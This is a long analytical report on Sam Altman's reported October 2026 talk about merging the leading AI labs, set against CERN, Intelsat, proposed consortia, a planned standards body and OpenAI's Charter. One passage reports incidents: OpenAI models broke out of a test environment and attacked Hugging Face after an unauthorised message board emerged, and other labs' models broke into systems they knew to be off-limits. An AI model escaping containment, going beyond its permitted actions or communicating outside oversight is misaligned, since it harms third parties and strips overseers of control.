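# Merging the leading AI labs: the second path in Sam Altman's October 2026 staff talk

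## What Altman told OpenAI's staff in October 2026

In mid-October 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described to the company's staff three ways the race to build superintelligence might end. One of them, which he called the "Demis plan", would merge the leading AI developers or pass their research through a single joint body. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is one of the few companies, known as frontier labs, that train the most capable AI models. Its closest rivals are Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its 2018 Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence would go well beyond AGI and be far more capable than people in nearly every field.

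Altman presented the merger as one of the proposals that people in the industry had already discussed, not as OpenAI's policy, and he seemed to prefer a different one. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), an account on a Chinese technology site, also says that the talk was not official strategy and that neither Google nor Anthropic has agreed to merge with anyone.

### One article and its retellings

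The talk became public on 19 October 2026, when The Information published *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* by Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati. They relied on two people with knowledge of the meeting, which took place the week before.

The Information sells its articles to subscribers, and the few lines free to read include only that Altman spoke to employees about three proposals for developing AI safely, that the industry had discussed all three, and that the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing developers of superintelligence. The headline also describes a single firm that melts everyone else's chips. The wider public has learned the names of the plans, Altman's opinion of them, his remark about competitors and his one-year horizon only from other outlets' summaries. *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, by 龙 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn,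 is the fullest of these.

The summaries agree on the main points, but this is weak confirmation because they all retell the same article. They are also imprecise in places. Sina's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026) calls the occasion an all-hands meeting, while *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), from the Pakistani newspaper The News International, calls it an "internal briefing". The latter also lists pre-release audits among the duties of the proposed inspection body, a detail that the longer summaries do not attribute to the talk. Only a phrase about GPUs and a one-line verdict survive in Altman's own English. The rest is paraphrase, often translated into Chinese and back.

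### An inspectorate, a merger or a single winner

The first path Altman described would keep the labs separate and have an international organisation enforce safety standards on them. His model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check countries' nuclear facilities. Both of The Information's sources thought he leaned towards this option, according to Sina. That would fit with *Governance of superintelligence*, an essay he published in May 2023 with OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which argued that the industry might need something like an IAEA. The agency they proposed could inspect advanced systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict systems above a certain level of capability or computing power. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find the developers it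 had to monitor.

Such an agency would need the cooperation of every country in which companies build frontier models. It would also need real powers, because inspectors who couldn't stop a dangerous release could only report on it. Huxiu asks whether inspectors could delay a release, enter a lab or examine an unreleased model, and finds no clear answer in Altman's reported remarks.

The merger is the more drastic idea. Altman named it after Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, who about ten years earlier had suggested an international AI institute modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In Altman's version, the main labs would either effectively merge or carry out their frontier research through one common institution, which would supply new models to the countries that cooperated. A true merger would stop the companies from competing with each other, while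 a joint institution could leave them in business with part of their research moved elsewhere. It is unclear from the summaries which arrangement he had in mind, or whether he had chosen between them.

The accounts are equally vague about who would take part. Sina opens with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under one roof, and Huxiu asks readers to imagine the same three companies, but 龙 says only that Altman mentioned the major AI companies. None of the accounts says who would run the merged body or which countries would receive its models. The News International comes closest to giving Altman's own opinion, reporting that he saw the plan as a possible alternative to an uncoordinated arms race and that it would require a high degree of coordination. None of the summaries says he endorsed or rejected it.

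He was much clearer about the last possibility, in which one company wins outright. It starts with recursive self-improvement, when an AI system can improve itself and help build better successors, so that each round of progress speeds up the next. The company that got there first would grow rich enough to cut every other developer off from computing power. Altman said it would "melt everyone else's GPUs", the graphics processing units on which developers train and run AI models. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," he said, as quoted by The News International. He told staff that he had included it only for completeness and did not want a single company to control advanced AI.

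Altman called this the "Eliezer plan", after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety who has warned for years that advanced AI may kill everyone. The label fits loosely. In a 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky argued that the first people to build a powerful enough AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", one large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroyed the world. To illustrate the scale required, he described nanomachines that would hunt down and burn all GPUs, though he wrote in the same essay that he did not advocate this. In Altman's retelling, as Sina remarks, money replaces the nanomachines, and Yudkowsky's emergency measure against extinction becomes a way for a company to corner the market.

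The name "Eliezer plan" may also have been a jab at Anthropic, some of whose leading figures have old connections with Yudkowsky. Sina cites one person familiar with the matter who said that people inside OpenAI took it that way, and 龙 attributes that reading to some of the staff. Anthropic is one of the companies that a merger would most need to include.

Sina observes that a merger and a single winner would both leave only one place in the world that can build the strongest AI. Whether companies get there by signing an agreement or by defeating their rivals matters a good deal for the transition, but rather less for how much power one institution holds afterwards. Altman told his staff that he wanted people to keep control of the technology and wanted to avoid too much concentration of power in the industry. By that standard, a merger needs a defence that an inspection body does not. On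 29 October, he publicly discussed a related subject in an interview with John Collison, released as Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*.

### Competing in the meantime

An inspection body and a merger both require companies or governments to coordinate on a large scale. Altman told staff that OpenAI had to avoid losing ground to its competitors before such coordination happened. In Huxiu's reconstruction of the commercial reasoning, when a lab holds back a model, its users switch to another product, outside developers build on another company's system, and investors reassess the lab. That week, according to a Sina report citing Reuters, Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing with a target valuation of $2 trillion, while OpenAI was hurrying to finish a funding round of about $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion.

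Only a month earlier, however, Altman had said in the interview for Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. It is hard to hold both positions unless the other labs slow down too, which is roughly what he had been asking them to do.

He also told staff that within the next year OpenAI would need to decide which of the paths to push for. Huxiu regards this as the real news of the talk, with some justification. Altman had supported international inspection since 2023, but here he presented it as one of three competing outcomes that the company would soon have to choose among.

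### Why the question came up then

Altman complained that the industry had come up with too few workable ways to limit how fast AI advances. Sina places this remark at the October meeting and Huxiu in earlier internal comments, so it is unclear when he made it. Either way, it helps explain why he spent time on such extreme proposals. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had suggested a milder one, in which the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how quickly they increased the computing power behind new models. Such an agreement would hold only as long as each developer trusted the others to keep to it.

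Events that summer had made the matter urgent. In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, the models hacked the infrastructure around the test, broke out of containment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible; OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. The immediate damage was limited, but observers told Booth that the incident was the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. A month later, OpenAI published its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), including an account of an unauthorised message board that had emerged before the attack.

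By October, according to 龙, models from Anthropic, Google and Meta had also broken into or damaged systems belonging to their makers or other companies, sometimes when the model "knew" that it should not. OpenAI was working intensively on new safeguards before its next major release. Sina attributes the timing of Altman's talk to these incidents, which is plausible, but none of the summaries quotes him making the connection.

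On 28 July, one week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the total later rose to 1,171. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If the companies succeed, they warned, capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and society may need to buy time. But they argued that any company or country that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors, and that nobody yet has a way to slow everyone down together. They therefore asked the US government to support international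 work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

News coverage tended to overstate what the signatories had asked for. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) is typical. The signatories had asked for the ability to slow down and left open when anyone should use it. A merger would be one crude way to provide it, because a single developer would have no competitors to wait for.

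Many in Altman's audience had signed the statement. Korbak, Wang and Balesni count 394 signatories at OpenAI in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. OpenAI had dismissed the three safety researchers shortly before the talk. They credit Wang with coining the term "pacing". In a letter to the company's safety committees, they warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. 龙 also mentions employees who privately doubted the company's commitment to safety.

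Altman had been moving towards some kind of joint slowdown for months. In July he said he had talked to White House officials about the need to adjust the pace of development, as JRJ's *OpenAI将踩下AI“刹车”？* (2026) notes. At another company-wide meeting, in the second week of September, he told staff that OpenAI might slow its frontier work, possibly together with several other labs, and admitted that some might refuse. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*, which relays a Bloomberg report on that meeting, adds that OpenAI had already slowed parts of its model development and paused some internal training. It also says that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether antitrust law would allow an industry-wide slowdown.

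Then, on 12 September, the heads of the main labs publicly agreed within nine hours. Amodei published an essay arguing that the labs must pace model development. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab formerly called xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis called the direction correct. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, also reports doubts. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down immediately without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements were an attempt to capture the regulators. Amodei conceded that American companies could slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allowed.

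By mid-October the leaders of the main labs had endorsed a slower pace but had not agreed on how to achieve it, and Altman was telling his staff that OpenAI could not be the one to fall behind. Huxiu said that on the day The Information published its report, Anthropic committed to proposing a policy framework for the speed of AI development by 15 January 2027, or explaining why it would not. The News International reported that a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had just adopted its charter and was working on rules for reporting breaches, hacks and rogue models.

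Altman has since proposed something more specific. On 30 November, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman wanted the labs to agree on limits to how intelligent a superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each step up. Such an agreement assumes several separate labs, so it is closer to the inspection body than to the Demis plan.

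## What merging the labs could mean

The News International reports that under the Demis plan, the main labs would "merge or channel their operational research through a single international consortium". 龙 gives the same two options in Chinese, so the ambiguity between a merger and a shared research body probably comes from The Information's original article or from Altman himself, rather than from a careless translation.

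The summaries also leave out who would own the joint body. It could be owned by private shareholders, one government, or a group of governments. Depending on the owner, a "merger" could take at least four forms, with very different people in charge.

### Four forms of a combined lab

A combined lab's most valuable asset would be the weights of its models, the billions of numbers set during training. Controlling the weights means controlling the technology in practice, because anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, strip out its safeguards or train it further.

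In a **full merger**, the companies come under one owner and one management and stop competing. Google DeepMind came from a small merger of this kind in April 2023, when Alphabet, Google's parent company, combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab. This was easy because Alphabet already owned both. OpenAI's board tried a harder merger in November 2023, in the days after it dismissed Altman. According to a Reuters report relayed by Sina, the board asked Dario Amodei to replace Altman and discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei, who had left OpenAI at the end of 2020 after disagreements about how to build AI safely, turned down both offers.

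In a **joint venture**, the companies stay separate but do a defined part of their work through a body they own together. The effect on competition depends almost entirely on how the contract defines that part. The venture might train the large general-purpose models, while its members adapt them and sell products built on them. The members would then compete on price, software and service, but no longer on who has the strongest model. If the contract also lets each member train its own frontier models, the race to build the strongest one continues outside the venture. Fourteen American chip makers chose a narrow definition in 1987, when they founded Sematech with federal money. They improved manufacturing methods together but kept designing and selling rival chips.

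Huxiu sees some benefit in pooling frontier research, since it could cut duplicated spending and leave more resources for safety work. But it asks who would lead the institution, and whether OpenAI would accept Google in that role or Google would accept OpenAI. The labs would compete inside the institution instead of in the market. This problem is worse in a joint venture than in a full merger, where the owners have to settle most of the leadership dispute before they sign. Each owner of a joint venture keeps a business that gains or loses from the venture's decisions, so the dispute could return with every new model.

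A **government-led national project** would absorb the labs, or their frontier work, into a programme that one state pays for and directs. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The US government owned the plants and the results, but it hired companies to do much of the work. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. A government could therefore take charge of frontier AI by contract, without buying OpenAI or Alphabet. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The programme was meant to win the race with China, so it would have ended competition only among the American labs.

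In an **international project**, several states set up and govern a developer under a treaty or other agreement. The companies don't have to be parties to the agreement. They might sell or license their technology to the project, work for it as contractors, or lose their best researchers to it. A treaty could also require member states to ban all other frontier training on their territory, which a private contract could not do.

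The following table sets out how each form would most naturally work, although a contract or treaty could change many of the answers.

| | Full merger | Joint venture | National project | International project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who owns the model weights** | The merged company | The venture owns new frontier models; each company keeps its older ones | The government, or contractors on the government's terms | The project, on behalf of its member states |
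| **Who decides on training and release** | The company's board and managers | A board that the member companies appoint | Officials who answer to one government | A council of member states and the director it appoints |
| **What members may still do alone** | Nothing, as they no longer exist separately | Sell their own products and do any research that the contract leaves out | Commercial work below a limit that the government sets | Anything that the treaty does not reserve for the project |
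| **Who receives the models** | Paying customers | The member companies, which sell them on | The government, then companies and allies of its choice | The member states, on terms in the treaty |

Altman's reported version resembles an international project in that the institution would supply its new models to the countries that cooperated. But this doesn't make it an international project, because a private company could also supply models to governments under ordinary contracts, and a national project could share them with allies. In any of these cases, as Sina points out, the institution alone would decide when to release the strongest models, which countries could have them and when to stop.

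The word "cooperating" also implies that some countries would not get access to the models. Access would be the reward for joining, and presumably for not building a rival. How well that worked would depend on how far ahead the joint lab was, because a country that already had models nearly as good would lose little by staying out.

### Where the name comes from

Neither Sina nor 龙 traces Hassabis's original idea of a CERN for AI to a speech or a document. His more recent statements are easier to date, and they describe different institutions. In October 2023 he told The Guardian that he would like to see a CERN for AI safety, an international centre for safety research, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the IAEA. By February 2025 he was advocating a bigger project, a "CERN for AGI" in which researchers from many countries would work together on frontier development itself. Alongside it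 he wanted a body like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere, and a sort of technical United Nations through which many countries could influence how people used the systems.

Altman, by contrast, presented the inspectorate and the joint lab to his staff as separate paths and said OpenAI would have to choose one. Hassabis's version combines them, which makes sense because a joint lab ends the race only if someone can check that nobody outside it is building a competitor.

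Hassabis was still talking about "setting up an international CERN equivalent for AI" in January 2026. He imagined the world's best researchers taking the final steps to AGI together, with scientific rigor. This is a plan for scientists to collaborate, and none of these statements is a proposal to merge the companies. With his label, Altman credits Hassabis with a much more drastic idea than Hassabis proposed.

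Hassabis has also doubted for some time that governments would cooperate well enough. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he told Axios (2025) that rules for AI work only if most nations agree to them, and that climate policy was a discouraging precedent. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's communiqué. In January 2026 he said that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be useless unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards. By April, in remarks published by Fortune (2026), he was describing DeepMind as only one actor among five or six other leaders, plus the Chinese labs. He said more international coordination would be ideal but was "very hard with geopolitics as it is today".

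Altman had published a version of the idea in May 2023, in *Governance of superintelligence*, an essay he wrote with Brockman and Sutskever. They argued that the leading developers needed some degree of coordination and named two ways to get it. Major governments could set up "a project that many current efforts become part of", or the developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grew each year, backed by a new international agency.

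The essay describes the joint project in only half a sentence, and readers have paid much more attention to its proposal for an inspection agency. It leaves open whether the companies would be bought out, hired or told to join, and which governments would take part. The phrase "major governments around the world" suggests more than one, so the project is closer to an international one than a national one. The essay would also leave companies and open-source developers free to build models below a high threshold of capability. Any of the four forms would need such a threshold, because otherwise the joint lab would have to take over the whole AI industry. The limits on intelligence that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 come from the essay's other option, the agreed yearly limit.

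### How CERN works

CERN is a laboratory near Geneva where scientists use particle accelerators that no European country wanted to pay for alone. Twelve states signed its founding convention in 1953, and the convention came into force the following year. CERN now has about 25 member states. Each sends two delegates to the governing council, usually one representing its government and one representing its scientists. The council approves the research programme and the budget, and appoints the director-general by a two-thirds majority of all members.

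Every CERN member state has one vote, and a simple majority is enough for most decisions, although the delegates try to reach consensus. Each state pays in proportion to its national income, so Germany provides about a fifth of the money but has about a twenty-fifth of the votes. Governments accept this because the decisions are about physics. It is hard to imagine the United States accepting the same rule for superintelligence, because a majority of small states could then decide whether to train or release a model built mostly with American technology. The United States is an observer at CERN, not a member, although thousands of American physicists have worked there.

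The convention also forbids military work and obliges CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. CERN gives up nothing by publishing, since no company could monopolize the Higgs boson, the particle its experiments discovered in 2012. The same rule would be dangerous for frontier AI. If the joint lab published its weights, every country and criminal group with enough computers could run its models, and the lab could not take them back. Altman's version would restrict the models to cooperating countries, so it already departs from CERN's approach.

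Money is another weak point in the comparison with CERN. European governments pooled their money because accelerators were too expensive to build separately. The AI companies do not have this problem, or not to the same degree. The funding round of about $30 billion that OpenAI was trying to complete in October would pay for CERN for well over a decade. The reason to pool AI research would be to end a race between labs that can afford to run it, and CERN's founders faced no such race. CERN's convention also does not stop members from building their own accelerators. The American Tevatron competed with CERN in the search for the Higgs boson until it shut down in 2011. Even inside CERN, two large teams, ATLAS and CMS, built separate detectors and analysed their data independently so that each could check the other. A lab with a monopoly on frontier AI would have to create that kind of internal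 competition deliberately.

CERN's members are states, and the universities that use it gained a machine without giving up a business. Huxiu argues that combining several companies is different from getting several universities to do research together, because each company has tied its models, data, capital and government contracts into its own business. Hassabis's analogy works quite well for the safety research centre he described in 2023, but it is little help in working out how to make three companies stop competing.

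### Designs for an international project

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues, some at Google DeepMind, split the idea of a CERN for AI between two institutions. The first would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models, but only for safety research. Ho and colleagues warned that it could draw safety researchers away from the labs that build the models. The second, a partnership of governments and companies, would develop frontier systems and distribute them to countries that might otherwise go without. Neither institution would require the labs to merge, and the labs could keep competing with each other.

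In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the other extreme, a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would fund it jointly, ban all other advanced development through a global moratorium, and share the benefits fairly among themselves. Companies could still build narrow AI, which does particular tasks, but not general-purpose frontier systems. The consortium would be heavily secured and closed to outsiders, unlike CERN, which hosts thousands of visiting scientists.

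MAGIC is unusually clear that members could do no frontier AI work on their own. It does not try to show that governments would agree to the moratorium, or to write the rules for enforcing it, and those are the hardest parts. The consortium would have no real monopoly until the moratorium was in place, and the states most able to build advanced AI would have the most to give up by joining.

Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that neither the Manhattan Project nor CERN was a good model for AGI, which would be a general-purpose technology with mostly commercial uses. They preferred Intelsat because it had real commercial stakes. The United States and its partners built the first worldwide system of communications satellites through that organisation.

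Intelsat began in 1964 with an interim agreement, which let the partners start building before they had agreed on its permanent form. The first satellite was in orbit within eight months. The organisation owned the satellites, while each country's telephone company or telecommunications agency invested in it and sold the service at home. Each partner's voting power depended on how much it invested. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created to represent the United States, began with 61 per cent of the votes and also managed the system. The other partners had 39 per cent between them, so they could never outvote Comsat, but for the most important decisions it needed the support of partners with at least 12.5 per cent of the total vote, roughly a third of their combined share.

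A permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and loosened American control. Each member government had one vote on general policy in an assembly. The board that ran the business still weighted votes by investment, which depended on how much each member used the satellites. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the total vote.

For frontier AI, weighted votes look more realistic than CERN's equal ones. The United States would be unlikely to hand its lead to a body in which it had one vote among many, and its partners would have little reason to fund one in which they had no influence. Intelsat's early rules gave the United States control and its partners some influence. Similar rules for AI would leave the United States in charge for years, which China would be unlikely to accept. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

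Intelsat's members could also build satellite systems outside it, but they first had to consult the organisation about technical compatibility and whether the new system would cause Intelsat significant economic harm. In 1984 the Reagan administration decided to allow private American competitors, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. By then the shared system had connected the world. An AI project meant to prevent a race could not allow competitors so readily, because one outside lab would be enough to restart the race.

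Another difference is that the United States entered Intelsat with one company already in place. Congress had chosen Comsat before the negotiations began, and no rival American satellite operators had to give way to it. In AI, at least three enormous companies are candidates for that role. One solution would combine two of the forms. The American labs could merge or set up a joint venture, and that company could represent the United States in an international project. This would fit both halves of The News International's sentence, though nothing in the accounts of the talk indicates that Altman had it in mind.

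### The standards body Hassabis now wants

By the time Altman named a plan after him, Hassabis was publicly promoting a far more modest idea, an American watchdog for frontier AI. On 14 July 2026 he published an essay calling for one and gave an interview about it for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The essay does not mention CERN or a merger.

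Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that any model above certain scores on a set of benchmarks should count as a frontier model, and its maker as a frontier lab. The rules would apply to closed and open models from any country but exempt start-ups and universities with weaker models. Labs would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its maker could deploy it in the United States.

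The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other dangerous abilities, as well as signs that a model was deceiving people or getting round its safeguards. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter. The labs would help write the early tests, but Hassabis wanted the body to develop its own secret tests later, so that companies could not train their models to pass them. Industry would provide most of the money, under federal oversight, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

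Every company would keep its weights, train what it liked and sell to whomever it liked, as long as its models passed. The proposal comes closest to a merger in its emergency clause, which would let the body coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the danger became serious enough. That would address the same problem as the Demis plan, each lab's fear of being the only one to slow down, while keeping several labs. It would also start in the United States and extend to the rest of the world later. Hassabis said in January that even a pause by the whole West would be useless without wider agreement, and in July he hoped that an American body would become the starting point for such an agreement.

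For a few weeks the plan seemed to have a chance in Washington. On 23 July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a regulator like FINRA, and that design choices then being made would decide whether it worked. But a draft executive order that would have provided federal oversight failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

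The companies went ahead anyway, and on 15 September OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). About ten days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the body's tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a hoped-for launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to Stan, its standards would cover how labs test new models before release, how they report safety incidents and how outside auditors earn certification. The authority would also support independent evaluators who work inside the companies. Anthropic has separately promised to propose a policy on such evaluators by 15 December, Huxiu reports.

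Without federal oversight, the new authority would be less like FINRA than the companies' comparison suggests. FINRA has power because brokerage firms that deal with the public must join it, and because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. A firm that FINRA expels can lose its business. The AI companies would join voluntarily, and Stan notes that they have not said what enforcement powers the new authority would have. That September, Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. The next day, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and he also asked for national and international standards.

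The three companies have also disagreed over whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to outside organisations. Huxiu explains that the choice matters because the testers would see unreleased models and have a large say in what counts as safe. The authority might favour the companies that founded it, while outside organisations would need someone to provide money, computing power and access. A full merger or a joint venture would raise the same questions about access and control, along with the much larger one of who trains the models.

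## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist, compared with a merger

A standards body would leave every company training its own frontier models. OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, went much further. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with too little time for safety precautions, so it promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

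This stop-and-assist clause addresses the same danger as the Demis plan, but by having one lab drop out and help the leader. OpenAI could act on it without a treaty or a matching promise from its rivals. The promise is only two sentences long, though, and almost every phrase leaves something important undecided.

### What each phrase leaves open

A "project" could be a company, a university group, a government programme or an international laboratory, such as a CERN for AI. If several governments founded such a laboratory and it came close to AGI before OpenAI did, the clause would commit OpenAI to helping it, provided OpenAI considered it value-aligned and safety-conscious.

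OpenAI did not define those two conditions. Researchers usually call an AI system aligned when it pursues the goals its developers intended, but here the word describes an organisation, and most naturally means that the project must share OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. The Charter also commits OpenAI to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, so OpenAI could reasonably ask whether a project would share the benefits widely. It's unclear whether a company that answers mainly to its shareholders, or a friendly country's military programme, would qualify. "Safety-conscious" is a weaker condition than "safe", since a lab can take safety seriously and still lose control of its models, as OpenAI did in July.

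The Charter's definition of AGI, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, is also hard to apply. "Most" could refer to hours, wages or occupations, and it is unclear whether manual work counts. A lab could automate nearly all of its own research, bringing the race that OpenAI feared to its last stage, long before its machines could do most of the world's paid work. OpenAI has set itself a similar goal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, the company announced in October 2025 that it wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and has since spoken more cautiously of humans and machines working together.

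OpenAI did offer a test for "close". A typical trigger "might be" that the other project has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", where success means building AGI. Nobody can measure that chance directly, and the rival holds the best evidence for estimating it, such as unreleased models and research results. If OpenAI's managers wanted to keep competing, they could put the figure at 45 per cent and no outsider could prove them wrong. The words "typical" and "might" also leave OpenAI free to choose a different trigger, earlier or later.

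"Before we do" could mean that the other project gets close to AGI while OpenAI is still far away, or that the other project is likely to finish first. Suppose that a rival has a 70 per cent chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has a 60 per cent chance. If the clause is about who will finish first, OpenAI should probably stand aside. If it is about who got close first, OpenAI might be free to continue, even though it is now behind, provided it passed 50 per cent before the rival did. The Charter also sets no minimum lead, so it is unclear whether a month would be enough.

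OpenAI competes with other labs by training frontier models, selling ChatGPT and access to its models, recruiting researchers and buying computing power. To "stop competing" could mean ending all of these activities, or only the training of new frontier models. OpenAI promised to stop competing only with the project it was helping, so it could still compete with other labs. In practice this would be almost impossible. If OpenAI were helping Anthropic, for example, any model good enough to beat Google's would also compete with Anthropic's.

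"Assisting" could mean as little as sharing safety research or as much as handing over computing power, staff and model weights. The Charter leaves these details to "case-by-case agreements", so the other project has to agree too. It might not want the help, especially if it had to give a former rival access to its secrets. Even a willing partner would need legal advice, since an agreement between competitors to stop competing can break antitrust law. The agreement could take almost any form, including a merger like the one OpenAI's board raised with Anthropic in 2023. The Charter also doesn't cover what happens if the leading project becomes reckless after OpenAI joins it, including whether OpenAI could take its people back and resume competing.

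### Who would decide

The Charter doesn't say who decides whether the stop-and-assist clause applies, and the clause has never had an outside panel, so the decision falls to OpenAI, which would have the most to lose by deciding that it did. OpenAI did once have an outside check on a related question, whether it had achieved AGI. For years, its contract with Microsoft provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, and a revision in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration that it had. The AGI provision appears to have ended on 27 April 2026 (Willison, 2026).

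Two boards at OpenAI would have a say. Since the company restructured in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose alongside its duties to shareholders. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the restructuring, counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board. All but two of them, Zico Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, also sit on the PBC's board. Those nine would be deciding on the charity's behalf whether OpenAI should stop competing, while also serving as directors of the company that would have to stop.

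One rule might help them. OpenAI agreed with the California Department of Justice (2025) that on safety and security issues the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If standing aside for a safer rival is a safety issue, the directors could not refuse merely because it would cost investors hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said it made its promise to stop competing and assist because it feared a race without time for precautions, which suggests that standing aside is a safety issue. But OpenAI has not publicly explained which issues count as safety and security issues, as Not For Private Gain (2026) complained. That group, which includes a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates, criticised the restructuring and now monitors how OpenAI carries it out.

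### The Charter and the April 2026 principles

OpenAI has never publicly withdrawn the promise. Willison found no changes to the Charter since at least March 2019, and the clause was still on OpenAI's website, word for word, on 16 August 2026.

By then OpenAI had a newer statement of its principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026. It lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, but does not include the promise to stop and assist. Altman came closest to that promise under resilience, where he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is a weaker commitment, because OpenAI would work with the other labs only for a time and then go on building AGI itself.

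*Their principles*, a commentary on Substack, called the missing promise the "merge clause" and counted 12 mentions of AGI in the Charter but only two in the new document. The count shows a change of emphasis, but not whether OpenAI still considers itself bound. Altman could easily have made that clear. Under the principle of adaptability, he promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, yet he did not mention the Charter. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) again described its work as guided by the five new principles.

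OpenAI's view of competition has also shifted. In 2018 it presented competition near the end of the race as a danger. In his April principles, Altman warned against leaving superintelligence in the hands of a few companies, and on 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman wrote that competition drives progress and "helps prevent a concentration of power". They still wanted shared limits on superintelligence, so they were still worried about a race. But anyone who relies on competition between labs to keep power dispersed will find it hard to justify helping one of them win, and at least as hard to justify a merger.

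Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in November 2025 and again in September 2026 how it would carry out the promise. The second time, it also asked the company to confirm that the promise still stood, and it wanted the answer in the PBC's first annual report on its mission, due that autumn. The promise is still official, but OpenAI has shown no sign of preparing to carry it out. The group's need to ask is good evidence of this, because it follows OpenAI's legal commitments closely.

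### Whether anyone could enforce the promise

The clause had firmer legal support before the restructuring, when the operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial arm placed the mission and the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI could create the new public benefit corporation only if the attorneys general of California and Delaware did not object, and they used this power to obtain 20 concessions.

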